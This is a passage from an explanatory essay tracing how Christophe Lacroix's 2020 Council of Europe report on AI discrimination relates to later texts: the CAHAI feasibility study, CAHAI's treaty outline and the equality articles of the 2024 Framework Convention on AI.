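# Christophe Lacroix's report on AI discrimination and its influence on Council of Europe AI law

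## What Lacroix's 2020 report asked for

*Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020), by Christophe Lacroix, is a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe about automated decisions that put women, minorities and poor people at a disadvantage. Lacroix completed it when Europe had hardly any law written for artificial intelligence (AI). The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI in 2024 and a recommendation to its member states on equality and AI in 2026. Both deal with matters that Lacroix raised, but it is harder to establish that his report was the reason, because several other bodies were asking for much the same things in the same years.

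### The Assembly and its texts

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states (47 until 2022). It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. Its 1949 Statute gives it two organs. The Committee of Ministers consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their alternates, with one vote for each state, and decides on treaties and on recommendations to governments. The Parliamentary Assembly, or PACE, consists of members of the national parliaments. It may debate almost anything within the Council's aims, but it can only make recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which need not act on them.

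An Assembly report opens with draft texts for adoption, followed by an explanatory memorandum in which the rapporteur (the member a committee appoints to write the report) sets out the evidence and reasoning. Under PACE's *Structure of the Revised Rules*, a draft revision of its procedure, the Assembly debates the report but votes on the draft texts. A proposal that appears only in the memorandum therefore remains the rapporteur's own.

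The vote can produce a resolution, a recommendation or both. EPTA, a network of European bodies that advise parliaments on technology, explains the difference in its *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. A resolution mostly expresses a view for which the Assembly alone is responsible, often with proposals to national legislatures. A recommendation carries proposals to the Committee of Ministers and needs a two-thirds majority. Neither text binds a government, but a recommendation starts a procedure. For example, the Assembly sent a recommendation on AI and employment in October 2020. The Committee forwarded it to four other bodies for possible comments and published a formal reply, *Artificial intelligence and labour markets*, in June 2021.

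Lacroix, a Belgian parliamentarian from the Assembly's socialist group, was rapporteur for its Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination. His report followed a motion of the same title by Thiéry, Bayr and colleagues (2019), which had 24 signatories, including Lacroix. The motion was for "specific and concrete proposals addressed to member States" and contained nothing about a treaty.

### How AI discriminates

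Lacroix focused more on how AI affects people than on how to define it. His subject was automated decision-making, especially with machine learning, in which a computer derives rules from a large set of past cases. These rules reproduce any unfairness in those cases. If a bank has tended to refuse credit to members of some group, a system that learns from its records will keep refusing them.

Amazon's recruiting tool is Lacroix's best-known example. The company spent years developing a system to vet job applicants, trained it on résumés received over a ten-year period, and abandoned it in 2018 because it showed gender bias. Lacroix does not explain how the bias arose, but the case fits his general account. If an industry has employed few women, its records are a poor guide to which women would do the job well, so the tool could have become biased without anyone at Amazon intending it.

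Lacroix accepts that training facial recognition on a wider range of photographs may correct some of its failures on dark skin, but he thinks this is far from enough where the police use the technology to identify suspects. Other gaps in the data are older than AI and harder to fill. For example, medical researchers long left women out of trials, so a system trained on the results has worse information about women's health than about men's.

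Removing ethnicity or sex from the data does not help much either, because other facts, such as a postcode, a parent's country of birth or a history of internet searches, can act as proxies for them. In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination over an advertising platform that let landlords and sellers hide housing advertisements from people interested in "hijab fashion". Proxies also cause problems when governments use them to measure inequality. Many states refuse to collect ethnic data and use country of birth instead, so they miss people whose families have lived in the country for generations and who still face discrimination over their skin colour or language.

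A system can also discriminate because of the objective its designers gave it. Facebook let advertisers choose whether to optimise for views, engagement or sales. If showing advertisements for homes for sale to a higher proportion of white users produced more engagement, the algorithm would do that, and black users would see fewer of them even though no advertiser had asked for it. The problem is worse in policing, because the error reinforces itself. Officers who search mainly poor neighbourhoods record crime mainly in those neighbourhoods. A system trained on their records sends them back there, and the new records appear to confirm the old ones.

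Lacroix partly blames the lack of diversity among the people who build AI systems. He reports that women in technology companies leave in mid-career twice as often as men, so more female graduates will not be enough. The link between developers' lack of diversity and discrimination is the least supported part of his argument. Online forms that suit only the simplest life histories, and chatbots with subservient female characters, do reflect their designers' assumptions. But he does not compare the products of mixed and homogeneous teams, and his examples do not fully support his claim that a lack of diversity "translates directly" into discriminatory AI.

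Opacity is a different problem, since it mostly hides discrimination and makes it harder to challenge. Soon after the Apple Card launched in 2019, hundreds of customers complained that men were getting credit limits many times higher than women in identical situations. Apple's staff could tell them only that the algorithm was responsible. Companies often treat the workings of such systems as valuable property, and sometimes their own engineers cannot explain a particular result.

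Lacroix acknowledges that most of his private-sector examples are American. His examples of government use include European ones, and the most detailed is the Dutch system SyRI, which combined several government databases to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. In one pilot project, the authorities matched the data of 63,000 people on low-income benefits, none of them under suspicion, with water companies' usage records to work out who lived alone. They found 42 cases of fraud, or one for every 1,500 people checked.

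A Dutch court later ruled that the legislation behind SyRI gave too little protection to private life and that the interference was out of proportion to the aim. Lacroix writes that SyRI's focus on poor neighbourhoods "could amount to" discrimination on the grounds of socioeconomic or migrant status, but he does not conclude that it did. The episode does show how little scrutiny such a system might receive. The Dutch parliament barely debated SyRI when it was introduced in 2006, although the data protection authority had warned about it.

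### Eight demands

Lacroix did not number his proposals, but they can be grouped into eight. Most of them are in Resolution 2343, PACE's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020), which the Assembly adopted from his draft. The table lists the main paragraphs for each proposal in the resolution and the memorandum.

| | Demand | Resolution 2343 | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
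| 1 | Antidiscrimination law that covers direct, indirect and associative discrimination, with an open list of grounds | 10.1, without the open list | 67, 68 |
| 2 | A shared burden of proof | 10.1, in weaker form | 69 |
| 3 | Equality bodies with adequate powers and resources | 10.3 | 70 |
| 4 | Testing before and after deployment, with human rights impact assessment | 4, 13 | 71, appendix |
| 5 | Notice to parliament and a public register of government AI | 11.2, 11.3 | 34 |
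| 6 | Diversity in education and in AI teams | 6, 12.1, 13 | 59 |
| 7 | Coverage of private as well as public uses | 13 | 26, 80 |
| 8 | International standards | 9, 14 | 4, 63 |

The first demand follows from the problem of proxies. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or system puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, as a credit score can when it uses postcodes. Discrimination by association concerns a person's real or supposed link with a group. For example, someone who reads about a religion online may lose an offer meant for everyone, whether or not they belong to that religion. Lacroix also wanted the list of protected grounds to be open, so that a court could recognise a ground the legislature had not named, but this request appears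 only in the memorandum.

Lacroix recommends the shared burden of proof in the EU's equality directives as a model. Normally a claimant has to prove the whole case. Under the shared rule, once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. This would help someone like a woman with an Apple Card who could show that a man in the same position had a much higher limit, but could not show why. PACE's resolution did not include this exact rule. It asked only that victims should not face a "disproportionate burden of proof", and a state could claim to meet that standard without adopting the shared rule.

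Lacroix also worried about proof in cases where the state is the accuser. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an algorithm compared annual tax data with fortnightly income and found discrepancies for people whose earnings were merely irregular, who then had to disprove the alleged debts. Lacroix discusses this as a reversal of the presumption of innocence, a concern beyond the usual scope of antidiscrimination law.

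Equality bodies are national public institutions that help victims of discrimination and promote equal treatment. They face the same secrecy as victims, and the Assembly asked states to give them full powers to deal with AI and support individual complainants, along with the resources to do both. This is among the most concrete demands, because one can check whether a government has given its equality body the staff and legal powers.

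Testing after deployment matters because a system that continues to learn may behave in ways its developers did not foresee. PACE's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* describes a hearing held in Paris for the report, where Aydan Iyigüngör of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that auditors could create artificial profiles and use them as testers. The resolution is much weaker on human rights impact assessment, a study of a system's likely effects on people's rights. It invites organisations to "consider building capacity" for a framework.

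The requests also differ in whom they address. The Assembly "calls on" member states to change their laws and "calls on" national parliaments to require notice and a public register, but the register covers only public authorities. A general invitation to design and test systems with equality in mind includes companies, and the Assembly "encourages" diverse teams. The resolution therefore covers private uses but puts less pressure on them than on public ones, although the national legislation that paragraph 10.2 asks for could apply to both.

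The resolution supports international standards less firmly than Lacroix's memorandum does. In the memorandum, Lacroix argues that national measures cannot be sufficient because the technology crosses borders, which makes international regulation "especially important". The resolution states only that such standards "appear to be needed", then calls on national parliaments to support the work of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), the Council of Europe committee then studying a possible legal framework.

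### One request to the ministers

The Assembly adopted Lacroix's resolution and recommendation on 22 October 2020. It had replaced its autumn session with a video conference because of the pandemic. PACE's *‘Enlarged’ Standing Committee* (2020) records that all Assembly members could speak, but only Standing Committee members, some 60 parliamentarians, could vote. They adopted both texts unanimously.

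Almost all the requests in the table were addressed to states, parliaments and companies. PACE's recommendation of the same title (2020), number 2183, was addressed to the Committee of Ministers, which could make a treaty, and contains a single request. The Assembly called on the Committee to take into account AI's "particularly serious potential impact" on equality and non-discrimination when it assessed whether an international legal framework was necessary and feasible. The recommendation refers to the resolution, which covers equality bodies, the burden of proof and registers, but it does not mention these measures itself or ask the ministers to put any of them into law.

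Even the wording was not Lacroix's own, since PACE's *Justice by algorithm* (2020) uses the same phrasing with policing in place of equality. That recommendation came from a report on policing and criminal justice by the Latvian parliamentarian Boriss Cilevičs, which the Assembly adopted on the same day as Lacroix's.

A third report of that day, by the Italian parliamentarian Deborah Bergamini, was far more ambitious. In PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Assembly recommended that the ministers support a binding legal instrument on AI, "possibly in the form of a convention". The instrument was to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, address everyone involved and include mechanisms for implementing it. The Assembly explained in its resolution of the same title (2020) that voluntary ethical principles do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight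 or accountability. The resolution also outlined what the instrument should contain, including an independent body to monitor compliance. It covered non-discrimination in only two words, under the heading of justice and fairness.

The Assembly debated seven reports on AI that day, and two besides Bergamini's led to similar requests. PACE's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) called for a dedicated instrument, preferably binding and open to countries outside Europe, and PACE's *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2020) called for a comprehensive European one. The rapporteurs had probably divided the work, since Lacroix notes that the Assembly's committees were preparing the AI reports in parallel and that he had left some questions to the others. Still, if the Assembly helped to bring about a treaty, Bergamini and her colleagues deserve more credit than Lacroix for asking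 for one. Leblanc's press article, *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention to regulate artificial intelligence*, led with the convention Bergamini had asked for, counted five reports and left out the one on discrimination.

### Influence and resemblance

If Lacroix had any influence, it must therefore be on the later texts' content about equality. Three kinds of evidence are relevant.

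The plainest evidence of influence is explicit acknowledgement. A later text may cite Lacroix, his report or Resolution 2343. A citation proves that the drafters knew of the work, but not that it changed what they wrote, since official texts often list related documents out of courtesy. The absence of a citation also proves little. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, PACE's leaflet on the seven reports, the Assembly had observer status in CAHAI, so its representatives could have argued a point there without being cited.

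Lacroix's report is dated 29 September 2020, and CAHAI had been at work since November 2019. Any passage that CAHAI had already drafted by the autumn of 2020 is very unlikely to come from the published report. Later passages might come from it, but they might equally come from the older texts Lacroix himself relied on.

The remaining possible evidence of influence is distinctive content that reappears in later texts, and Lacroix's eight demands differ greatly in how useful they are for this. A public register of government AI and periodic impact assessments are also in Cilevičs's resolution, PACE's *Justice by algorithm* (2020), so finding them in a later law is almost no evidence of Lacroix's influence. Equality bodies, discrimination by association and the burden of proof are better evidence, because neither Bergamini's resolution nor Cilevičs's deals with them. But they are not unique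 to him; he took the shared burden of proof from EU law, where other drafters could also have found it. If several of them appeared together in one later text, in wording close to his, that would be less likely to be a coincidence, especially if an earlier draft of that text had lacked them.

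## The feasibility study of 2020 and the treaty outline of 2021

By the time the Assembly voted on Lacroix's texts, CAHAI had been at work for almost a year. The Committee of Ministers had given it a mandate on 11 September 2019 to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. According to the Council of Europe's web page *CAHAI*, the ministers told the committee to build on existing standards and to take "due account of a gender perspective", of social cohesion and of the rights of people with disabilities. Equality was therefore on CAHAI's agenda a year before Lacroix finished his report. The instruction does not mention race or ethnic origin, which account for many of his examples.

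All 47 member states sent representatives to CAHAI. Six observer states, including the United States and Japan, also took part, along with companies, universities, civil society groups and other international organisations. The Assembly's secretariat had a place, as did the office of the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, which had published its own recommendations on AI in May 2019.

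### What the dates allow

CAHAI planned its study before Lacroix completed his report. The Council of Europe's *Draft table of contents of the feasibility study* (2020) is dated 16 June and already has a chapter on AI's opportunities and risks for human rights. CAHAI's Policy Development Group, which drafted the study, first met on 21 and 22 September, a week before the date on Lacroix's report. An early version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020), followed on 13 October, and the group met again on 15 and 16 October. The Assembly voted on 22 October. CAHAI adopted the final text on 17 December, at the end of a three-day meeting. The Assembly's president, Rik Daems, spoke at its opening, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

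The published report therefore cannot have influenced CAHAI's mandate, its plan for the study or the September meeting. It could have influenced the study's wording, because the drafters kept revising during the eight weeks between the Assembly's vote and the study's adoption. The final text cites a report that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published on 14 December, three days before CAHAI adopted the study. The Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis (2020) reported that its co-founder Eleftherios Chelioudakis, a member of the drafting group, had worked on the text for four months. The Assembly's officials may also have discussed Lacroix's findings with CAHAI before he published them, though these documents contain no record of it.

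### The principle on non-discrimination

The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) proposes nine principles for a future legal framework, each with a list of rights for individuals and duties for states. The fourth is "Non-Discrimination, Gender Equality, Fairness and Diversity". CAHAI accepted that many treaties already prohibit discrimination but argued that the prohibition needs adapting to AI.

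Its main reason was the problem of proxies. A court would normally treat rejecting job applicants by postcode as indirect discrimination, but a machine learning system may find a combination of facts that identifies ethnic origin almost perfectly. It is then less clear that the rule is neutral. Whether the discrimination is direct or indirect matters because the law usually lets a defendant justify indirect discrimination more easily. CAHAI expected disputes over this distinction and over what would count as a justification, but did not propose how to resolve them.

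CAHAI described the right to non-discrimination as including protection from intersectional discrimination, in which several characteristics act together and cannot be separated. For example, a recruitment system might treat women and members of a minority each fairly on average, but still reject most women from that minority. CAHAI thought AI especially prone to this because it looks for correlations between features, whereas national laws tend to consider one ground at a time.

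CAHAI also listed unjust treatment based on "new types of differentiation". It took its example from Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018). An online shop might discover that users of a certain web browser are willing to pay more, and charge them higher prices. No antidiscrimination law protects the users of a browser. CAHAI noted that some experts would rather fill this gap with a catch-all clause than with more protected grounds. The item appears in a list of rights, but CAHAI described the problem without saying what right a person would have.

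The duties are more concrete. States must make sure that the AI systems they use do not lead to unlawful discrimination, harmful stereotypes or wider social inequality, and should apply the strictest scrutiny in areas such as policing, asylum, health, social security and employment. Their procurement rules should require non-discrimination, and independent auditors should check systems for discriminatory effects before deployment, with periodic audits afterwards. Elsewhere in the study, CAHAI recommended that public authorities not buy from suppliers who refuse to waive trade secrecy when it gets in the way of a human rights impact assessment. This would give the authorities some leverage over companies that hide how their products work.

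CAHAI also wanted states to set requirements for private systems, in proportion to the risk. These would cover data quality, missing data about women, and the objective that an algorithm optimises, which caused the problem in Lacroix's example of housing advertisements on Facebook. CAHAI asked states only to "encourage" diversity in the AI workforce. It also wanted them to encourage AI systems that could counter existing discrimination, including by human decision-makers.

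The rights and duties were CAHAI's non-binding suggestions for what a treaty could include. CAHAI warned in its conclusions that a binding text should not be "overly prescriptive".

### Comparison with the eight demands

Nearly everything Lacroix asked for has some counterpart in the study. The table gives the main paragraphs, and the lists of rights and duties come directly after them.

| | Demand | Paragraphs of the study | Difference from Lacroix or the resolution |
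|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide antidiscrimination law | 106 | Adds intersectional discrimination; mentions "erroneous associations" only as a risk |
| 2 | Shared burden of proof | 113, 121 | Refers to the actual rule, unlike Resolution 2343 |
| 3 | Stronger equality bodies | 160 | Wider powers are optional; resources appear only in a footnote |
| 4 | Testing and impact assessment | 106, 157, 169 | Asks for independent audits before deployment |
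| 5 | Notice to parliament, public register | 108, 165 | Suggests registers; no notice to parliament of new systems |
| 6 | Diversity | 106 | Much the same |
| 7 | Private as well as public uses | 106, 122–124 | Firmer on private uses than the resolution |
| 8 | International standards | 177, 179 | Proposes that a treaty be considered |

Most of these similarities are poor evidence of influence, because others made the same requests. The burden of proof, equality bodies and discrimination by association are more useful as evidence.

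CAHAI wrote that remedies should include compliance with the general rules on "the sharing and reversal of the burden of proof" in antidiscrimination law. This is closer to Lacroix's memorandum than to the resolution the Assembly adopted. CAHAI was less firm in its list of duties, where it wrote that states "could also consider" ensuring that these rules apply, together with class actions.

Still, the footnote to this passage cites a general policy recommendation by the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), the Council of Europe's monitoring body on racism, rather than Lacroix.

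CAHAI suggested that states could extend the mandate of existing institutions, including equality bodies and ombudsmen, so that they could resolve complaints about AI. In a similar footnote, it attributes to ECRI the request to give equality bodies adequate powers and resources, which is the core of Lacroix's demand. CAHAI also cites a 2020 report on AI by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

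Of the three demands most useful for tracing Lacroix's influence, the one on discrimination by association is the least visible in the study. A footnote on proxy discrimination cites an academic article by Sandra Wachter with "discrimination by association" in its title, but CAHAI did not ask states to prohibit it. The study therefore touches on all three demands, but in scattered places, in wording unlike Lacroix's and with references to other people's work.

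### Citations and common sources

CAHAI knew of Lacroix's report. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* refers to it by subject twice, in a footnote and in a paragraph listing the seven reports of 22 October. The study does not name Lacroix or cite Resolution 2343 or Recommendation 2183.

CAHAI gave Bergamini's report much more attention than Lacroix's. It called her report "of significant relevance", cited it in the chapter on democracy, and quoted the Assembly's request for a binding instrument when it discussed the case for a convention. It also gave the numbers of her resolution and recommendation. Nine days before the Assembly voted, the October draft mentioned her forthcoming report by title and described its main proposal. It said of the other reports only that several committees had begun work. CAHAI could cite an Assembly report where it found one useful, but it did not cite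 Lacroix's in its passages on equality.

Older sources explain much of the resemblance. ECRI had commissioned Zuiderveen Borgesius's study, and CAHAI cited it in five footnotes, including those on proxies, the limits of existing law and the web browser. The Council of Europe's October draft already relied on it for the argument that antidiscrimination law does not cover some unfair distinctions made by AI. The evidence of influence is stronger for this study than for Lacroix's report, because CAHAI used the study before the Assembly's vote and credited it for particular points.

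The Commissioner for Human Rights had addressed many of the same topics in *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019). Its ten areas for action include human rights impact assessment, independent monitoring, non-discrimination and equality, and human rights standards in the private sector. CAHAI refers to this document when suggesting that oversight bodies could report to national parliaments. That suggestion was the closest CAHAI came to the parliamentary scrutiny Lacroix wanted.

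The Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1, on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, in April 2020. CAHAI credits it with recommending that both public and private organisations carry out human rights impact assessments. It carried more weight than an Assembly resolution could, because the ministers had adopted it themselves and had told CAHAI to work from the Council's existing standards.

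These three texts do not account for everything, at least as CAHAI cites them. On the burden of proof, CAHAI cited a different ECRI document. On the lack of diversity in the industry, it cited research by the AI Now Institute, which found in 2019 that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. That leaves hardly anything for which Lacroix is the only plausible source.

A comparison of the October and December drafts slightly supports the case for Lacroix's influence. In October, the chapter on risks has two short paragraphs on equality, which cover bias and opacity and dismiss the idea of removing all bias from AI as "wishful thinking". The December version adds proxies, intersectional grounds, data that underrepresent women, and the shortage of women and minorities in the AI sector. It also has new footnotes on equality bodies and the burden of proof. These changes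 are what one would expect if somebody had given the drafters Lacroix's report in the meantime.

However, the drafters rewrote the whole chapter, not just the part on discrimination. An editorial note in the October draft had already suggested summarising Catelijne Muller's report for CAHAI on AI and human rights. The final principle on non-discrimination also cites the record of the drafting group's September meeting, which ended before Lacroix's report came out. An Assembly official may still have raised the burden of proof and a colleague added the reference to ECRI, since a footnote shows where a rule can be found, not who suggested it. But the simpler explanation is that CAHAI took the rule from ECRI.

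### The ministers' reply

The Committee of Ministers took eleven months to answer the Assembly, adopting its reply to Lacroix's recommendation on 22 September 2021. It had first sent the recommendation to CAHAI and two other committees for information and possible comments. The ministers shared the Assembly's concerns about equality and recalled that the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter already require states to respect it.

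The ministers then turned to the feasibility study, which they had taken note of at a meeting in Hamburg in May 2021. They correctly wrote that the study contains "numerous references" to AI's impact on equality and non-discrimination, but they did not attribute any of those references to the Assembly. They described a possible framework with a binding instrument on general principles and further instruments for particular sectors. Negotiations on the binding instrument were to start by May 2022.

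Finally, the Committee promised to "bear in mind" the Assembly's recommendation in "future work in this field". The Assembly had asked more specifically that the ministers consider equality when they assessed whether a legal framework was necessary and feasible. By September 2021, nine months had passed since CAHAI finished its feasibility study, and the ministers had already decided to give priority to the work. The promise could still affect what went into a treaty, but it came too late for most of that assessment.

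The reply does not mention the burden of proof, equality bodies, registers or audits, which is unsurprising because the recommendation had not mentioned them either. The ministers did not promise an article on equality or say what bearing the recommendation in mind would involve.

Parts of the ministers' reply to the Assembly closely follow CAHAI's wording and were apparently taken from it. Both texts say AI offers "major opportunities for individual and societal development", and both mention using it to "detect and mitigate human bias". No passage on equality in the feasibility study resembles Lacroix's text this closely.

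### What remained in the outline

CAHAI finished its last task at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021. The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which went to the ministers in February 2022, contains CAHAI's proposals for the content of a binding treaty, followed by ideas for additional instruments. Two paragraphs in the treaty part deal directly with equality.

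In paragraph 27, CAHAI proposed a provision on equal treatment and non-discrimination in the development, design and application of AI, to prevent "unjustified bias being built into AI systems" and discriminatory effects from their use. Paragraph 28 adds provisions to uphold gender equality and the rights of vulnerable groups and people in vulnerable situations, "including children", throughout a system's life cycle. CAHAI's mandate had included gender equality from the start. It had also included disability, but paragraph 28 does not mention disability, so disabled people would have to rely on the reference to vulnerable groups.

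These paragraphs omit much of the detail of the 2020 principle, including intersectional discrimination, new kinds of differentiation, independent audits, procurement rules and a more diverse workforce. The next paragraph proposes checks on whether data are representative, and another nearby recommends provisions on auditability, but neither is specifically about discrimination. CAHAI kept impact assessment within the overall framework but thought the treaty need not include the particular method.

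The Council of Europe's outline is also narrower on public services. In 2020 CAHAI wanted the highest scrutiny for AI in health and social security. A year later it recommended that the treaty contain only general rules on public administration and leave health care, education and social benefits to separate instruments. A welfare system like SyRI would still fall under the general rules, but the treaty would not address the specific risks of using AI to check people on benefits.

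CAHAI explained this restraint as a way to avoid duplicating existing human rights law. It wanted the treaty to adapt rights to AI only where careful examination showed that current standards gave too little protection. This test was hard to meet for equality because plenty of law already covered it. Yet the 2020 study had argued that the existing right to non-discrimination needed adapting because of proxies and unprotected groups. The two paragraphs of the outline do not take up that argument.

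CAHAI did want the treaty's principles to apply to private as well as public uses of AI, as Lacroix had demanded. For the public sector, it also recommended access to an effective remedy, a right to human review and meaningful information about the role of AI in a decision, with exceptions for overriding interests. This could help someone find out why a system had refused them a benefit. But CAHAI did not recommend sharing the burden of proof, so a claimant who still could not see how the system worked would have to rely on national law.

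## The equality articles of the 2024 Framework Convention

CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty between June 2022 and March 2024. The Committee of Ministers had asked it for a framework convention, which sets out general principles and leaves each state considerable freedom in applying them. The ministers also wanted the treaty to be "conducive to innovation".

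Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The European Commission represented the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The wording on equality therefore had to suit countries bound by neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the EU's equality directives, which Lacroix used as his model for the shared burden of proof.

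It is hard to establish who proposed what. Legal scholar Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the public records of CAI's ten plenary meetings do not show individual states' positions. The drafting group's meetings were confidential. CAI published four drafts, and the organisation Statewatch published some governments' comments on the first. If somebody argued for Lacroix's demands in the drafting group, these documents would probably not show it.

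### The last three months

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 has many square brackets marking wording still under discussion. The equality article, then Article 9, has none, so CAI had apparently more or less settled it. In March 2024 the ministers sent the Assembly the finished text, the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). The equality article is Article 10 in that version and differs in two places, both in its second paragraph.

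The December text required states to "adopt measures" against inequality. By March, CAI had changed this to "adopt or maintain", which lets a state fulfil the duty with laws it already has. CAI also added that the measures must relate to AI systems. Without that limit, a state might have had to tackle inequality in general.

The preamble changed more. The December draft expressed "deep concern" that discrimination in digital contexts prevents women and members of other groups from fully enjoying their rights. The March text expressed concern about "the risks of discrimination" and their "potential effect" on inequality. CAI thus replaced a statement about existing harm with one about possible harm. It also dropped a bracketed reference to the rights of "discriminated groups".

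The most important change for equality was in Article 3, on the treaty's scope. In December CAI was still considering three options for private companies. One would have applied the whole treaty to them on the same terms as to public authorities, but CAI chose a weaker rule. Stoyanova compared the available drafts with the feasibility study and concludes that the negotiations lowered the level of protection, not least because the treaty regulates private actors only indirectly. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

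### Article 10

Article 10(1) requires each state to adopt or maintain measures "with a view to ensuring" that activities in the life cycle of AI systems respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination, "as provided under ...". CAI used this last phrase instead of defining discrimination, so the extent of each state's obligation depends on the law it already has.

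The explanatory report lists what that law may include. Its global examples include the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the UN conventions on racial discrimination and on discrimination against women, among others. For European states, it also lists Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, its Protocol No. 12 and the EU's equality directives. A country that has accepted only some of these treaties is bound only by those treaties and its own law. The drafters wrote that they did not intend any provision to create new human rights or human rights obligations.

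The first paragraph therefore mostly adds a duty to check whether existing law works for AI. The drafters wanted states to consider regulatory, technical or other solutions to the ways bias gets into AI systems. They listed developers' stereotypes, the underlying model, unrepresentative training data, and biased surroundings where a system operates or continues to learn. They also included people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement. Much of this resembles Lacroix's account of how AI discriminates, but the drafters called these problems well documented and cited nobody for them.

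The second paragraph is more ambitious and commits each state to measures meant to overcome inequalities and bring about "fair, just and equitable outcomes". According to the explanatory report, states should work against structural and historical inequalities as well as forbid treating a person less favourably without an objective justification. Where appropriate, they should also take account of the views of the people affected.

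Suppose a bank's credit system gives women lower limits because its training data come from decades when few women had their own accounts. Under the first paragraph, the question would be whether the state's law treats this as unlawful discrimination, and a court might accept the bank's justification. The second paragraph could still require the state to address the outcome, such as by setting standards for training data, even if no customer could win a claim.

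However, states need only act "in line with" their existing human rights obligations, and the explanatory report says they can comply by applying their existing frameworks to AI. A government could argue that its current equality policy is sufficient, and the treaty contains no measure of progress to test that argument. This paragraph of the treaty also has no clear counterpart in Lacroix's eight demands or in the two paragraphs on equality in CAHAI's outline, although CAHAI's 2020 study had called on states to prevent AI from increasing social inequality.

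### Articles 17 and 18

Article 17 requires governments to apply the treaty "without discrimination on any ground". A state could breach it by setting up a complaints procedure for people harmed by AI and opening it only to its own citizens. A biased recruiting tool would fall under Article 10 instead.

The words "on any ground" look like the open list of protected grounds that Lacroix wanted. The drafters took the meaning of discrimination from existing human rights treaties, which usually have open lists. They also acknowledged that the grounds may vary between states.

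Article 18 requires states to take "due account" of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of people with disabilities and of children. It restores a reference to disability, which CAHAI's outline had left out of its paragraphs on equality. The article refers to both domestic law and international obligations because some states have laws on these subjects but have not ratified the relevant UN conventions. The explanatory report adds that a state may not use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform this duty.

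### The eight demands in the treaty

| | Demand | Articles | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide antidiscrimination law | 10, 17 | Existing law, whatever it covers; no mention of indirect discrimination or discrimination by association |
| 2 | Shared burden of proof | 14 | No such rule; information for contesting decisions |
| 3 | Stronger equality bodies | 26 | Independent oversight with powers and resources, but not necessarily by equality bodies |
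| 4 | Testing and impact assessment | 16 | A duty to assess and monitor risks; testing "where appropriate" |
| 5 | Notice to parliament, public register | 8, 14 | General transparency; neither notice to parliament nor a register |
| 6 | Diversity | 20 | Digital skills for everyone; nothing on the make-up of AI teams |
| 7 | Private as well as public uses | 3 | Both, but each state chooses how to deal with private uses |
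| 8 | International standards | The whole treaty | A binding treaty open to countries outside Europe |

The treaty satisfies the eighth demand best, but Bergamini had made that demand much more clearly than Lacroix. It also goes further than Resolution 2343 on the fourth demand. In the resolution, the Assembly only invited organisations to consider building capacity for impact assessment, whereas Article 16 of the treaty requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights. These measures should apply throughout a system's life cycle and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, tests before first use and after significant changes. The explanatory report adds that testing may include giving independent auditors access. However, Article 16 is weak evidence of Lacroix's influence, because Cilevičs and the Committee of Ministers had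 also asked for impact assessments in 2020.

The burden of proof, equality bodies and discrimination by association would be better evidence of Lacroix's influence, but none of them appears in the treaty's articles. CAI tried to give claimants more information to prove their case with instead of sharing the burden of proof. Article 14 requires states to ensure that relevant information about certain AI systems is documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected, and that it is sufficient for them to contest a decision. This helps with the secrecy that worried Lacroix, but a claimant might still lose if the information turns out to be inadequate. Under a shared burden of proof, a company that could not explain a suspicious pattern would lose the case.

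The convention comes closer to including equality bodies. Article 26 requires effective oversight of compliance with the treaty by one or more bodies that act independently and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources, which is much of what Lacroix wanted for equality bodies. Each state chooses these bodies and could comply by giving the whole task to its data protection authority. The explanatory report mentions equality bodies as possible overseers, as candidates for AI training and as institutions with which other authorities should cooperate.

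The drafters noted that digital training may particularly benefit women, girls, indigenous peoples and other underrepresented groups. Such training might eventually bring more women into AI companies, but Article 20 does not require or encourage companies to hire them.

### Two people the treaty might help

The difference between public and private uses is easiest to see by comparing two people in states that have ratified the treaty, once it is in force.

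A welfare office might stop a woman's benefits because a system like SyRI wrongly flagged her as a likely fraudster. Article 3 applies the treaty in full to public authorities and to private contractors acting for them. Under Article 16, the state should have had rules for assessing the system's risks before the office used it. Under Article 14, the woman should receive enough information to contest the decision and be able to complain to an authority. Article 15 entitles her to effective procedural safeguards, which according to the explanatory report should include human oversight, such as having a person review the decision.

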